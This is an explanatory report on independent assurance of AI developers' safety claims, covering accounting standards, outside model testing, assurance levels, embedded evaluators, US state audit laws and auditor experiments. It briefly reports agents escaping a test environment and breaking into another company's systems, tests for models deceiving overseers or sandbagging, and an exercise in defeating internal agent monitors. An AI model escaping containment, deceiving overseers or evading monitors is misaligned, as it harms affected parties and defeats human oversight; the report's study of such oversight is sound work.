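# Independent assurance of AI developers' safety claims: its effect on risk judgements and why staff may resist it

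## What is independent assurance, and how does it differ from a company's own safety report?

In independent assurance, an assessor who does not answer to the people who made a claim examines it and states an opinion on whether it holds. A familiar example is the audit of company accounts, in which management prepares the figures and an outside auditor signs an opinion on them. Companies also pay for assurance on other matters, such as their environmental record or the security of customer data. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make comparable claims about the safety of their systems, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors with access to confidential information should check them.

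A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, safeguard or procedure meets a stated standard or keeps a risk below a stated level. Developers often publish such claims themselves, most prominently in a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Brundage and colleagues point to a difficulty with relying on either developers or outsiders alone. Developers know their systems well but have an interest in how they look, while outsiders may have no such interest but often lack the access they need to judge the risk.

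The vocabulary of assurance comes almost entirely from accounting. Its main source is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts, such as sustainability reports and compliance with the law. The standard predates today's AI models, so applying its terms to AI developers is an analogy, though a fairly close one.

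### One claim, three documents

Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards block requests for help with writing malicious software. Nobody can test this claim as stated, because it doesn't specify which requests count, what counts as blocking, or how many requests may get through. The developer therefore revises the claim to say that, under a written test protocol, the safeguards on the current version of the model block at least 98% of these requests.

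A developer might support a safety claim with a descriptive report, an account of what someone did and found, with no opinion on whether the claim holds. For example, its safety team might write that it sent the model 2,000 requests of type X, that the safeguards stopped 1,974, and that it retrained a filter after noticing that most of the failures came in long conversations. The report can be accurate and teach an expert a great deal, but the same people chose the requests, scored the replies and decided which failures to mention.

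The developer could instead hire a laboratory to put 500 fresh requests to the model in an agreed way, and the laboratory might report that the safeguards stopped 489 and missed 11. Accountants call this agreed-upon procedures. Under the XRB's *ISRS (NZ) 4400*, New Zealand's standard for this work, readers draw their own conclusions from the findings. The International Federation of Accountants' guide *Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* (2020) says that the practitioner obtains no assurance and expresses no opinion. In this example, the safeguards stopped 97.8% of requests, slightly under the promised 98%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points either way, so the reader still has to work out whether the developer's claim holds.

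An assessor who gives an assurance opinion has to go further and state a conclusion, against named criteria, on whether a claim holds. Adapted from the IAASB's model wording, the opinion might read: "In our opinion, the developer's statement that its safeguards block at least 98% of requests of type X under protocol P is, in all material respects, fairly stated." To sign this, the assessor has to settle what the laboratory left open. In agreed-upon procedures the parties agree on the steps, whereas in an assurance engagement the assessor decides what to test and how much, and may have to do more if something unexpected turns up. Here the assessor might have to send several thousand more requests and decide whether a shortfall of a fifth of a percentage point is "material", meaning that it would matter to anyone who relies on the claim.

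The Center for Audit Quality's *The Role of Auditors in Company-Prepared Cybersecurity Information* (2020) describes a similar division for computer security. Under an American reporting framework, management describes its security programme and asserts that it meets the criteria, and the auditor gives an opinion. The centre, which represents auditors of public companies, also distinguishes attestation from a readiness assessment, in which an accounting firm looks for gaps in a company's controls and recommends repairs. An outside expert who tells an AI developer how to improve its filters is doing similar advisory work. This may make the model safer than an opinion would, but it doesn't give outside readers a conclusion.

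### The parts of an attestation

Attestation means formally examining someone else's claim and issuing an assurance opinion on it. It involves three parties: the developer, who makes the claim and is responsible for the safeguards; the assessor, who examines the claim; and the reader, who relies on the result and may be a board member, regulator, customer or investor. The assessor and the reader can judge the same risk quite differently, because the assessor has seen the logs and talked to the engineers, while the reader may have only a few pages to read.

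Criteria are the benchmarks an assessor measures against, and the IAASB says they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A test protocol made up only of English requests would be incomplete if customers write in forty languages. A protocol would not be neutral if the developer built it from requests its safeguards already refuse, and it would be unreliable if two assessors could score the same partial refusal differently. Vague expectations do not qualify as criteria, so an assessor cannot give an opinion on the bare claim "our model is safe".

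Readers also need to see the criteria, which is awkward when the test requests are themselves dangerous. The board's rules allow an assessor to use criteria available only to the intended readers, provided the report carries a warning that it serves a specific purpose.

The assessor then collects evidence, which must be sufficient and of good enough quality, and must weigh evidence against the claim as well as evidence for it. The assessor also asks the developer to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. The board still expects the evidence to be persuasive rather than conclusive, and less objective when it concerns the future. Most safety claims are partly about the future, because readers want to know whether the safeguards will stop the next attacker. The board suggests that an assessor reporting on a company's controls might warn that a finding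 about the past does not carry over to later periods, when conditions may have changed. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

The IAASB calls an engagement a "direct engagement" when the assessor takes the measurements and reports a verdict, without the company having measured anything first. An AI evaluator who designs original tests of a model and then judges the results is closer to this than to attestation. American accountants use "attestation" more broadly. Under the definitions given by CAMICO, an insurer, it includes agreed-upon procedures, which do not produce an opinion. The narrower international definition is more useful for AI, where the issue is whether the assessor gives an opinion. Brundage and colleagues draw a related distinction between verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is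 true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it.

### How strong the opinion is, and which way it goes

Assessors usually give one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assessor reduces the risk of approving a materially wrong claim to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work and accepts a higher risk. In the example, an assessor giving limited assurance might interview the safety team, check that the published figures follow from the logs, and rerun a small sample. For reasonable assurance, the assessor would want to test the safeguards on a large sample of independent requests and find out who inside the company can switch them off.

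An assessor giving reasonable assurance states a positive conclusion ("in our opinion, the statement is fairly stated"), while one giving limited assurance uses a double negative ("nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the statement is wrong). The IAASB does not assign a percentage to either level. Limited assurance can range from slightly more than trivial comfort to just short of reasonable assurance, so the assessor has to summarise the procedures and tell readers that the level is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. An assessor who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance cannot simply relabel the job as limited assurance.

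Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels. It runs from audits that rely heavily on information from the company to audits that could rule out deliberate deception by the company. They think the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

An opinion also has a direction:

- An unqualified opinion (the IAASB's term is "unmodified") means that the claim holds in all material respects.
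- A qualified opinion means that it holds "except for" something specific, for instance requests in languages that the filter handles badly.
- An adverse opinion means that the fault is so large and widespread that the claim does not hold.
- If the developer withholds the logs and the assessor cannot form a view, the assessor may disclaim an opinion or withdraw.

An assurance opinion concerns the developer's claim, which may be modest. A developer that promises to block 60% of dangerous requests, and does so, can earn an unqualified opinion on a dangerous system, while one that promises 99.9% and reaches 99% may receive an adverse opinion on a much safer system. Readers who treat a favourable opinion as a sign of low risk will therefore sometimes misjudge which of two systems is safer.

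### Four features that people run together

People who call for "independent audits" of AI tend to mean that someone gives an opinion, that this person is independent, that the public can read the result, and that the assessor faces consequences if the opinion is wrong. In practice, each of these can occur without the others.

The laboratory in the example may be wholly independent and still give no opinion. IFAC's *Proposed ISRS 4400 (Revised), Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* provides for practitioners to disclose their independence "or lack thereof", which treats independence as separate from the kind of report they issue. Independence also comes in degrees. Accountants consider both whether the assessor's judgement is free of improper influence and whether it appears so to outsiders, and they watch for threats such as a financial stake, long familiarity with the client, or having to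 review one's own work.

An assurance opinion can stay within the organisation it concerns. *The five elements*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), requires at least one reader other than the party responsible for the matter under examination, but both may belong to the same organisation. For example, the board can read an opinion on an operation that management runs.

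Liability is the least settled of the four. According to the IAASB, whether an assessor owes a legal duty to a particular reader depends on the circumstances and the jurisdiction, and the lack of a restriction on who may use a report does not by itself create that duty. Signing a report therefore exposes the assessor to some liability, but a reader cannot tell how much from the signature.

An internal audit unit checks its own organisation's controls and reports to management, the board or both. A SOC 2 report, by contrast, presents an accountant's examination of a service provider's controls over matters such as security and privacy.

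| | Opinion from an assessor? | Independent assessor? | Leaves the company? | Assessor liable if wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | No, though it may cite outside findings | No, the developer writes it | Yes, at release | There is no assessor |
| Internal audit report | Sometimes | In part: separate from the staff under review, but usually on the same payroll | Usually not | Depends on contract and local law |
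| SOC 2 report | Yes | Yes, as a professional requirement | Yes, to specified parties | Possibly, depending on the case and jurisdiction |

The middle row is the hardest to classify. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a unit that is independent because it reports directly to the board, but they accept that an in-house team may raise more doubts about its independence than an outside provider. The SOC 2 row is also less clear-cut in practice. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, practitioners worry that software vendors who promise reports within weeks are pushing accounting firms to cut corners, and that a firm's independence comes into question if a referral platform has promised the client a favourable outcome. Large AI developers do hold SOC 2 reports,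 but these cover the handling of data and systems, not whether the model refuses requests of type X.

### Caution and accuracy

A conservative risk judgement is a higher risk rating given on the same evidence. Suppose two assessors have identical files on the 98% claim, and one puts the chance that the claim is false at 30% while the other puts it at 10%. The first is more conservative, but which is more accurate depends on how often such claims turn out to be false. If about one in ten does, the second assessor's judgement is better and the first overstates the risk.

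An assessor can err by passing a false claim or by objecting to a true one. The IAASB's definition of engagement risk covers only the first error, an inappropriate conclusion on a claim that is materially wrong. An assessor could bring that risk to zero by objecting to everything, but the opinions would then be worthless because readers could not use them to tell good safeguards from bad. Other rules discourage this, notably the duty to weigh evidence on both sides, but the definition still leans towards caution.

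Caution may still be the right policy when missing a fault is far worse than raising a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is false, *M* the loss from missing a fault and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Objecting is worthwhile when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed fault is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the assessor should object once *p* passes 10%. The low threshold already accounts for the high stakes, so the assessor should estimate *p* as accurately as possible. Someone who also inflates *p* because the stakes are high counts them twice. If assurance raises people's risk ratings in an experiment, this therefore shows that they became more conservative, but testing whether they also became more accurate requires a case with a known answer.

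### Two questions, and why auditors supply most of the evidence

The same assurance engagement may raise the assessor's estimate of risk and lower the reader's. Having to sign an opinion may make an assessor more wary. In one experiment, internal auditors rated fraud risk higher when they had to issue an assurance report. The reader may well become less worried, because assurance, as the IAASB defines it, is meant to raise its users' confidence.

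Staff may resist independent assurance. Under the same standard, the assessor asks the organisation whether it knows of any actual, suspected or alleged intentional misstatement, and will want unrestricted access to the people who did the work. Engineers who were content to describe their tests may be less comfortable with an outsider judging whether the company's claim about those tests is true.

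Most of the experiments on both questions come from auditing, which is easier to study. Internal audit alone dates back to the 1930s, as Gomez and colleagues note, and has developed formal methods since. Researchers can recruit people who write opinions for a living, give them all the same file, and change one thing, such as the kind of report they must produce. Assurance of AI safety claims is harder to study this way. Brundage and colleagues write that standards for outside assessment are still at an early stage, that contracts are written case by case and outsiders rarely see their terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of work that uses confidential information. The audit experiments are good evidence about how people behave when they must give an opinion under settled criteria. An assessor of an AI safety claim may have to help invent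 the criteria first, which could make the assessor more cautious than an auditor, or less cautious because there is no firm standard to apply.

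## Which AI safety claims do outsiders check today, and who gives an opinion on them?

Outsiders already examine a good deal of AI developers' safety work, but few state whether a developer's claim holds. More often they provide test results, comments on the developer's methods, or a critique of its reasoning. The evidence on these checks is directly about AI developers. It covers how the checks work and who sees the results, but doesn't measure whether the checks change anyone's view of the risk.

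### Test results

Some outsiders test a model and report what it did. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one arrangement in which an outside laboratory applies its own methods to an early version of a model. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had laboratories test how well the model could work alone on long tasks, whether it would deceive its overseers, whether it could plan laboratory work in biology, and how well it could attack computer systems. Some testers received versions without the usual safeguards, so they could see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Others could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, because this text may reveal that the model is underperforming on purpose.

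In the other arrangement, individual experts try the model on problems from their own field and fill in a survey. OpenAI invited a panel of them to test biological scenarios they had devised on a version of the model that answers any request, and to score how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI then used the scores as evidence in its pre-release assessment and drew the conclusion itself.

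A laboratory may go further and conclude that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. OpenAI describes such work as open-ended testing, in which the outside team makes its own claim, so it is closer to a direct engagement than to attestation. The conclusion can be highly relevant to a developer's claim, but it isn't an opinion on that claim. For example, a laboratory that finds a model unable to complete a set of hacking tasks hasn't said whether the developer's safeguards keep the risk of a cyberattack below the level the developer promised.

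### Comments on method and reasoning

Other outsiders review what the developer has done. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain them to be dangerous in biology or computer security. It ran the experiments itself, because few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment, and spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers. It changed the final procedure after hearing from them, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. The reviewers mainly gave advice, though OpenAI calls the process confirmation of its claims.

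The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report by an association of AI developers, sorts outside work by purpose. Outsiders can confirm the developer's own assessment, probe its conclusions with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Confirmation comes closest to attestation, because it starts from what the developer has already concluded. The forum divides it into three activities:

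- In replication, the assessor reruns the developer's tests, most usefully where a result falls close to a danger threshold. This can turn up scoring errors, or show that small changes in the wording of a request alter the result. The assessor needs a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get.
- In a methodology review, the assessor asks whether the tests measure the right thing, for instance whether a hacking exercise tests real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. The assessor doesn't run anything, so mistakes made during the tests go unnoticed.
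- In a holistic review, the assessor follows the whole argument from the evidence to a claim such as "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". The argument may take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers look for unstated assumptions and for places where the developer has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

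A reviewer who ends a holistic review by writing that the evidence supports the claim has given something very like an assurance opinion, but one who does the same work and instead sends the developer a list of weak points has not. The forum allows either. Its report excludes auditing and regulatory compliance, and the forum acknowledges that assessors' results are hard to compare without technical standards. It also warns that the documents in a holistic review describe how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they work under attack.

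### Who gets access, and who controls the text

Developers vary widely in the access they give outside testers and in the control they keep over publication. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices, compared outside testing at eight developers, relying partly on the companies' own survey answers. It found no mention of independent outside evaluation for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

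OpenAI named nine outside organisations that had tested GPT-5, and the longest continuous access before release lasted between two and three weeks. xAI reported giving unnamed testers more than five weeks. Google DeepMind gave its testers, also unnamed, between three and five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These testers chose their own methods and could query the model with its safety filters switched off, but they handed their analyses and raw data to Google DeepMind, whose staff rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Readers of those reports therefore get the developer's judgement of the evidence and may never learn what the testers thought of it.

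Assessors who write their own reports often need permission to publish. According to the institute, those who test unreleased models for Anthropic or OpenAI may publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. OpenAI also has the final say over which excerpts appear in its system cards. Once OpenAI releases a model, its assessors can test the released version and publish without approval. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that evaluators could publish without its approval after a model's release.

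OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. However, the contract excerpts it has published require written approval before any publication, and they do not limit the grounds for refusal to confidentiality or accuracy. They also treat the output of unreleased models, and the assessor's work on them, as confidential. OpenAI may well never have withheld approval because a finding was unwelcome, but outside readers cannot check this. The assessor's judgement may therefore be entirely independent, but what readers learn of it depends on what OpenAI approves.

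The institute reports that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had begun using the model widely inside the company. The tests could still inform the decision to release the model, but they came too late to inform a decision about internal use.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Readers of these reports also need to know how much the assessor could have missed. Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. Each level involves longer engagements and deeper access than the one below it.

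| Level | Time and access | What an assessor might conclude | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
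| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least; partial access to model internals, logs, incident records, staff from several departments | The company's internal tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Faults in areas the assessor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
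| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the most relevant to current practice. At AAL-1 the assessor relies largely on the company's own account of how it works, while at AAL-2 the assessor gathers most of the evidence directly, repeats a sample of the company's tests, and checks that the model it is examining is the one customers use. AAL-4 is based partly on how arms control treaties are verified, and might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

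In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in current practice. They recommended it as a baseline, with AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. They expected AAL-2 to become achievable by mid-2026 if developers and assessors invested in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year.

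The scale grades confidence, which is only one part of an assurance opinion. Its creators point out that an assessor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. An assessor could also do months of work at AAL-2 and publish findings without saying whether any particular claim is true. The AAL-1 conclusion in the table has the negative wording of limited assurance, but it doesn't define "reliably" or "novel", so two assessors with the same results might disagree about whether they could sign it. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit in some other fields.

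### Embedded assessments

Most outside testers query a model remotely, which tells them little about how a developer uses it internally. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent evaluators about as much access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee doing similar work would have. The evaluators would usually work in the company's offices, as the paper notes inspectors already do in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

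Two such assessments had taken place by the time they wrote. In March 2026 one staff member from METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Both engagements let outsiders see live internal operations, which AAL-1 doesn't, but neither lasted longer than an AAL-1 engagement, and each covered only a small part of the company.

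Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. These public pledges promise outsiders access but leave open what the evaluators will produce. Charnock and colleagues describe options that range from publishing nothing to publishing a detailed report.

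Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of, at a minimum, how well the developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models pursue their intended aims. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with their evidence and any recommendations the developer hadn't yet acted on. The developer could redact sensitive details but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators would tell readers if a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. This would give readers much more than the contract terms at OpenAI do, although the reports could still be purely descriptive.

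Embedding also makes an evaluator less independent, since someone who shares an office with the engineers for years will become very familiar with them. But the evaluator will also understand far more of what goes on there. Whether the extra knowledge outweighs the lost independence probably depends on how often the evaluators change.

### What the law requires

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, and the third, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on them, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

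The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with Section 10 of the Act. These developers are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The auditor must be competent in the safety of such models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

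The criteria therefore come from Section 10, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must explain how the developer sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, protects its models from theft and uses outside evaluators. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

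The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must include "a description of whether the large frontier developer has substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

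Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, so they don't automatically see the full text. The developer may redact for reasons such as trade secrets, security and public safety, and must explain each redaction as far as those reasons allow. The Act creates no private right of action (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so members of the public who think an audit was poor can't sue under it.

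Neither California's existing law on advanced AI models nor New York's requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley. In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors. One of them, whose signed text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a process for recognising "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. The agency will look at their methods, staff and independence. Each recognised organisation will send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards and methods, but the report need not disclose the organisation's conclusions about any developer. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. If a developer commissions an audit under a recognised standard and someone later sues over harm,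 the audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the second law, on the registration of AI auditors, as enacted on the same day. An earlier version, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, required auditors to register with the state before performing any AI audit required by state statute. Lawmakers may have changed those terms before the signing. If they kept them, the law restricts who may perform mandatory audits but does not itself require any.

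Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, according to an appendix quoted by Charnock and colleagues. By the Future of Life Institute's summary, a signatory is excused if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe or has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. Otherwise, it must give evaluators enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. The evaluators look for "systemic risk" in the model itself, which is closer to what most safety claims are about than an audit of legal compliance. They can do this without giving an opinion on the developer's claims about that risk.

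### How much of this is attestation?

Very little of today's outside checking is attestation in the strict sense. Laboratories that test unreleased models mostly answer questions they chose themselves, and reviewers of method mostly give advice. Holistic review could qualify if the developer and the reviewer agreed on the criteria beforehand and the reviewer then committed to a conclusion, but the Frontier Model Forum doesn't ask for either.

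The Illinois audit will come closer to a conventional attestation, since it combines an outside assessor, written criteria and a signed result, but I would still hesitate to call it one.

Section 10 doesn't require the developer to declare its own compliance first, so the IAASB might class the audit as a direct engagement. The Act refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and doesn't specify whether the auditor must reach limited or reasonable assurance. Two auditors could therefore sign similar reports after doing very different amounts of work.

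The subject of the audit matters more than its classification. Developers largely write their own frameworks, so a developer that sets its danger thresholds too high could follow its framework and receive a clean report. The ban on misleading statements reduces this problem, because an auditor checking compliance with all of Section 10 would have to consider whether the developer's public claims about catastrophic risk are materially false. But the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer could comply fully and still be wrong about how dangerous its model is.

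## Does having to give an opinion make assessors rate risks higher?

Having to give an opinion probably makes assessors rate risks higher, although there is little direct evidence. In one experiment, internal auditors rated fraud risk higher when they had to give the public an assurance opinion than when they only had to describe their work. In related experiments, auditors' ratings also changed with other consequences of their answers, sometimes downwards. All of this evidence comes from auditing rather than from AI developers. It concerns assessors' own judgements of risk, before anyone reads the report.

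### Boyle's experiment

*The Need for an Internal Auditor Report to External Stakeholders* (2008) considered the case for an internal audit report to outsiders, who usually have little direct information about what internal audit does. *The Effects of Internal Audit Report Type and Reporting Relationship* (Boyle, 2012) tested how issuing such a report would affect auditors' judgement.

The participants in this doctoral research were practising internal auditors. Boyle told different groups that internal audit would issue one of the following:

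- no report outside the company, which was normal practice at the time
- a descriptive report to the public on internal audit's activities
- an assurance report to the public on the company's internal controls
- both of these public reports

Boyle also varied whether the head of internal audit reported mainly to management or to the chair of the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts and the auditors. This made eight versions of the exercise. Each auditor saw only one, so nobody could compare versions and guess what Boyle was testing. The auditors then rated the risk of fraud and the control risk, the risk that the company's controls will fail to prevent or catch a serious error.

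Auditors who had to give the public an assurance report rated fraud risk higher than those who had to give only a description or nothing at all. Auditors who had to give both reports also rated it higher, so adding a description didn't cancel the effect of giving an opinion. Boyle's abstract reports the direction of these differences but not the average ratings, so we can't tell from it how large the effect was.

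Boyle published a journal version with Todd DeZoort and Dana Hermanson in 2015. It had 108 participants, according to *From Compliance to Strategic Partnerships*, a review of 77 studies of internal audit's role in risk management. Eight versions would leave only 13 or 14 auditors in each. Comparing the half who had to give an assurance opinion with the half who didn't would be more sensitive, but even then the study could miss real differences. If ratings had a standard deviation of about 20 points on a 100-point scale, as fraud ratings did in two Dutch experiments on auditors, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 11 points, and would often miss a smaller one. Small studies that find an effect also tend to exaggerate it. Boyle's result is therefore better evidence that ratings rise than of how much they rise.

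### Opinion, publicity and subject

The auditors who had to publish a description gave lower fraud ratings than those who had to give an opinion. Both groups' work would be public, so publicity alone can't explain the difference. If the same holds for AI, having to sign a conclusion would make a developer's staff more wary than knowing that their test results will appear in a system card.

However, the two reports differed in subject as well as in whether they contained an opinion. The descriptive report covered internal audit's own activities, while the assurance report covered the company's controls. Some auditors may have rated risk higher simply because they were thinking harder about the controls. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to include a report that gives the results of tests on the controls without a conclusion, like the laboratory's finding that the safeguards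 stopped 489 of 500 requests. Boyle didn't include one. System cards usually discuss a model's tests and risks directly, so their writers may already have the relevant dangers in mind. Having to give an opinion might therefore increase their caution less than it did for Boyle's auditors.

Boyle's experiment compared giving an opinion with giving a description. All the assessors were internal auditors, so it cannot show whether outsiders rate risk higher than employees do. Independent assurance of an AI developer would change both the assessor and the task, since it replaces a description by staff with an opinion from an outsider. The experiment also cannot show whether the higher ratings were more accurate, because the exercise had no correct answer.

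### A direct line to the board

Boyle's auditors rated control risk higher when the head of internal audit mainly answered to the chair of the audit committee. For fraud risk, the same difference was only marginally significant. Boyle's abstract mentions an effect of report type only for fraud risk, which is a little odd because the assurance report was about controls. *From Compliance to Strategic Partnerships* describes the journal version as finding higher control risk ratings from auditors who issued an assurance report and answered to the audit committee. Ratings rise in both accounts, but the accounts differ on which rating was higher when auditors gave an opinion.

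An earlier experiment found the opposite effect of reporting line on fraud ratings. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) studied 172 experienced internal auditors, who rated fraud risk lower when they reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management. The auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to the committee, so they lowered their ratings. This suggests that the direct line to the board that Gomez, Buick and colleagues propose for internal audit at AI companies could make some auditors reluctant to report a high risk.

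A later experiment by Chacko (2020), *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, did little to settle the matter. It surveyed internal auditors in the United States and India. Some companies use internal audit to train future managers, and Chacko expected career auditors to rate fraud and control risk higher than auditors training to be managers, especially when they reported to the audit committee chair instead of the chief financial officer. The two groups gave similar ratings, and the reporting line didn't significantly change the difference between them.

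Chacko treated a more conservative judgement as a sign of higher audit quality. This is a common way to read such experiments, but it assumes that auditors normally rate risk too low.

Norman and colleagues also tested decomposition, in which an auditor breaks the judgement of fraud risk into parts instead of making it all at once. It affected internal auditors differently from external auditors. A change in the type of report may therefore affect AI evaluators differently from auditors, since most AI evaluators have never worked under auditing standards.

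### When auditors must consult an expert

The Dutch experiments give the most detailed figures on how a rule can raise an assessor's ratings when the evidence is unchanged. The Netherlands had introduced a standard requiring auditors who see signs of fraud to consult a technical expert in their firm, though firms could decide how strictly to apply it. In *The Effect of Audit Standards on Fraud Consultation and Auditor Judgment*, Gold, Knechel and Wallage (2010) tested whether applying the standard strictly would affect how auditors rated the fraud risk itself.

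The participants were 208 managers, senior managers and partners at training sessions held by four audit firms, with an average of 17 years' experience in public accounting. Each played the partner in charge of auditing an office furniture maker. The company appeared to have shipped products without sending invoices, so its records might show too much stock and too few sales. A warehouse manager hinted that someone had manipulated the figures, while the chief financial officer blamed a new computer system.

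Under the strict rule, the auditor had to consult an expert and follow the advice, and the expert would review any further tests. Under the lenient rule, the auditor could choose whether to consult an expert and whether to follow the advice. Everyone then estimated the probability that the stock problem indicated material fraud and the probability that they would consult an expert. The figures below are average answers out of 100. Those for the first experiment are adjusted for differences in the auditors' experience and firm size.

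| | Lenient rule | Strict rule | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of fraud, experiment 1 | 58.1 | 65.6 | 0.06 |
| Probability of fraud, experiment 2 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 0.03 |
| Probability of consulting, experiment 1 | 60.5 | 72.8 | 0.05 |
| Probability of consulting, experiment 2 | 57.7 | 82.1 | below 0.01 |

The second pair of results is unsurprising, since a mandatory rule ought to make people consult more. The first pair is more troubling, because a rule about whom to consult is not evidence of what happened to the furniture. Gold and colleagues regard the higher fraud ratings as a possible bias that could lead auditors to do unnecessary work on honest clients.

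They suspected that auditors raised their fraud ratings to justify consulting. Adjusting statistically for how likely each auditor was to consult roughly halved the effect of the strict rule on fraud ratings in the first experiment and almost eliminated it in the second. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the auditors answered both questions on the same occasion. The strict rule may have made some of them more suspicious of fraud first, and therefore keener to consult, which would produce much the same statistical result.

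The effect on fraud ratings came mainly from senior auditors. Managers consulted more under the strict rule but didn't significantly raise their estimates of fraud in either experiment. Partners and senior managers raised theirs significantly in the second experiment, from 58 to 71. In the first experiment, Gold and colleagues also varied whether the company showed many warning signs, such as a history of aggressive accounting, or only a few. Under the strict rule, senior auditors put the probability of fraud at 75 for the company with many warning signs and 59 for the one with few. Under the lenient rule, their estimates were 57 and 60.

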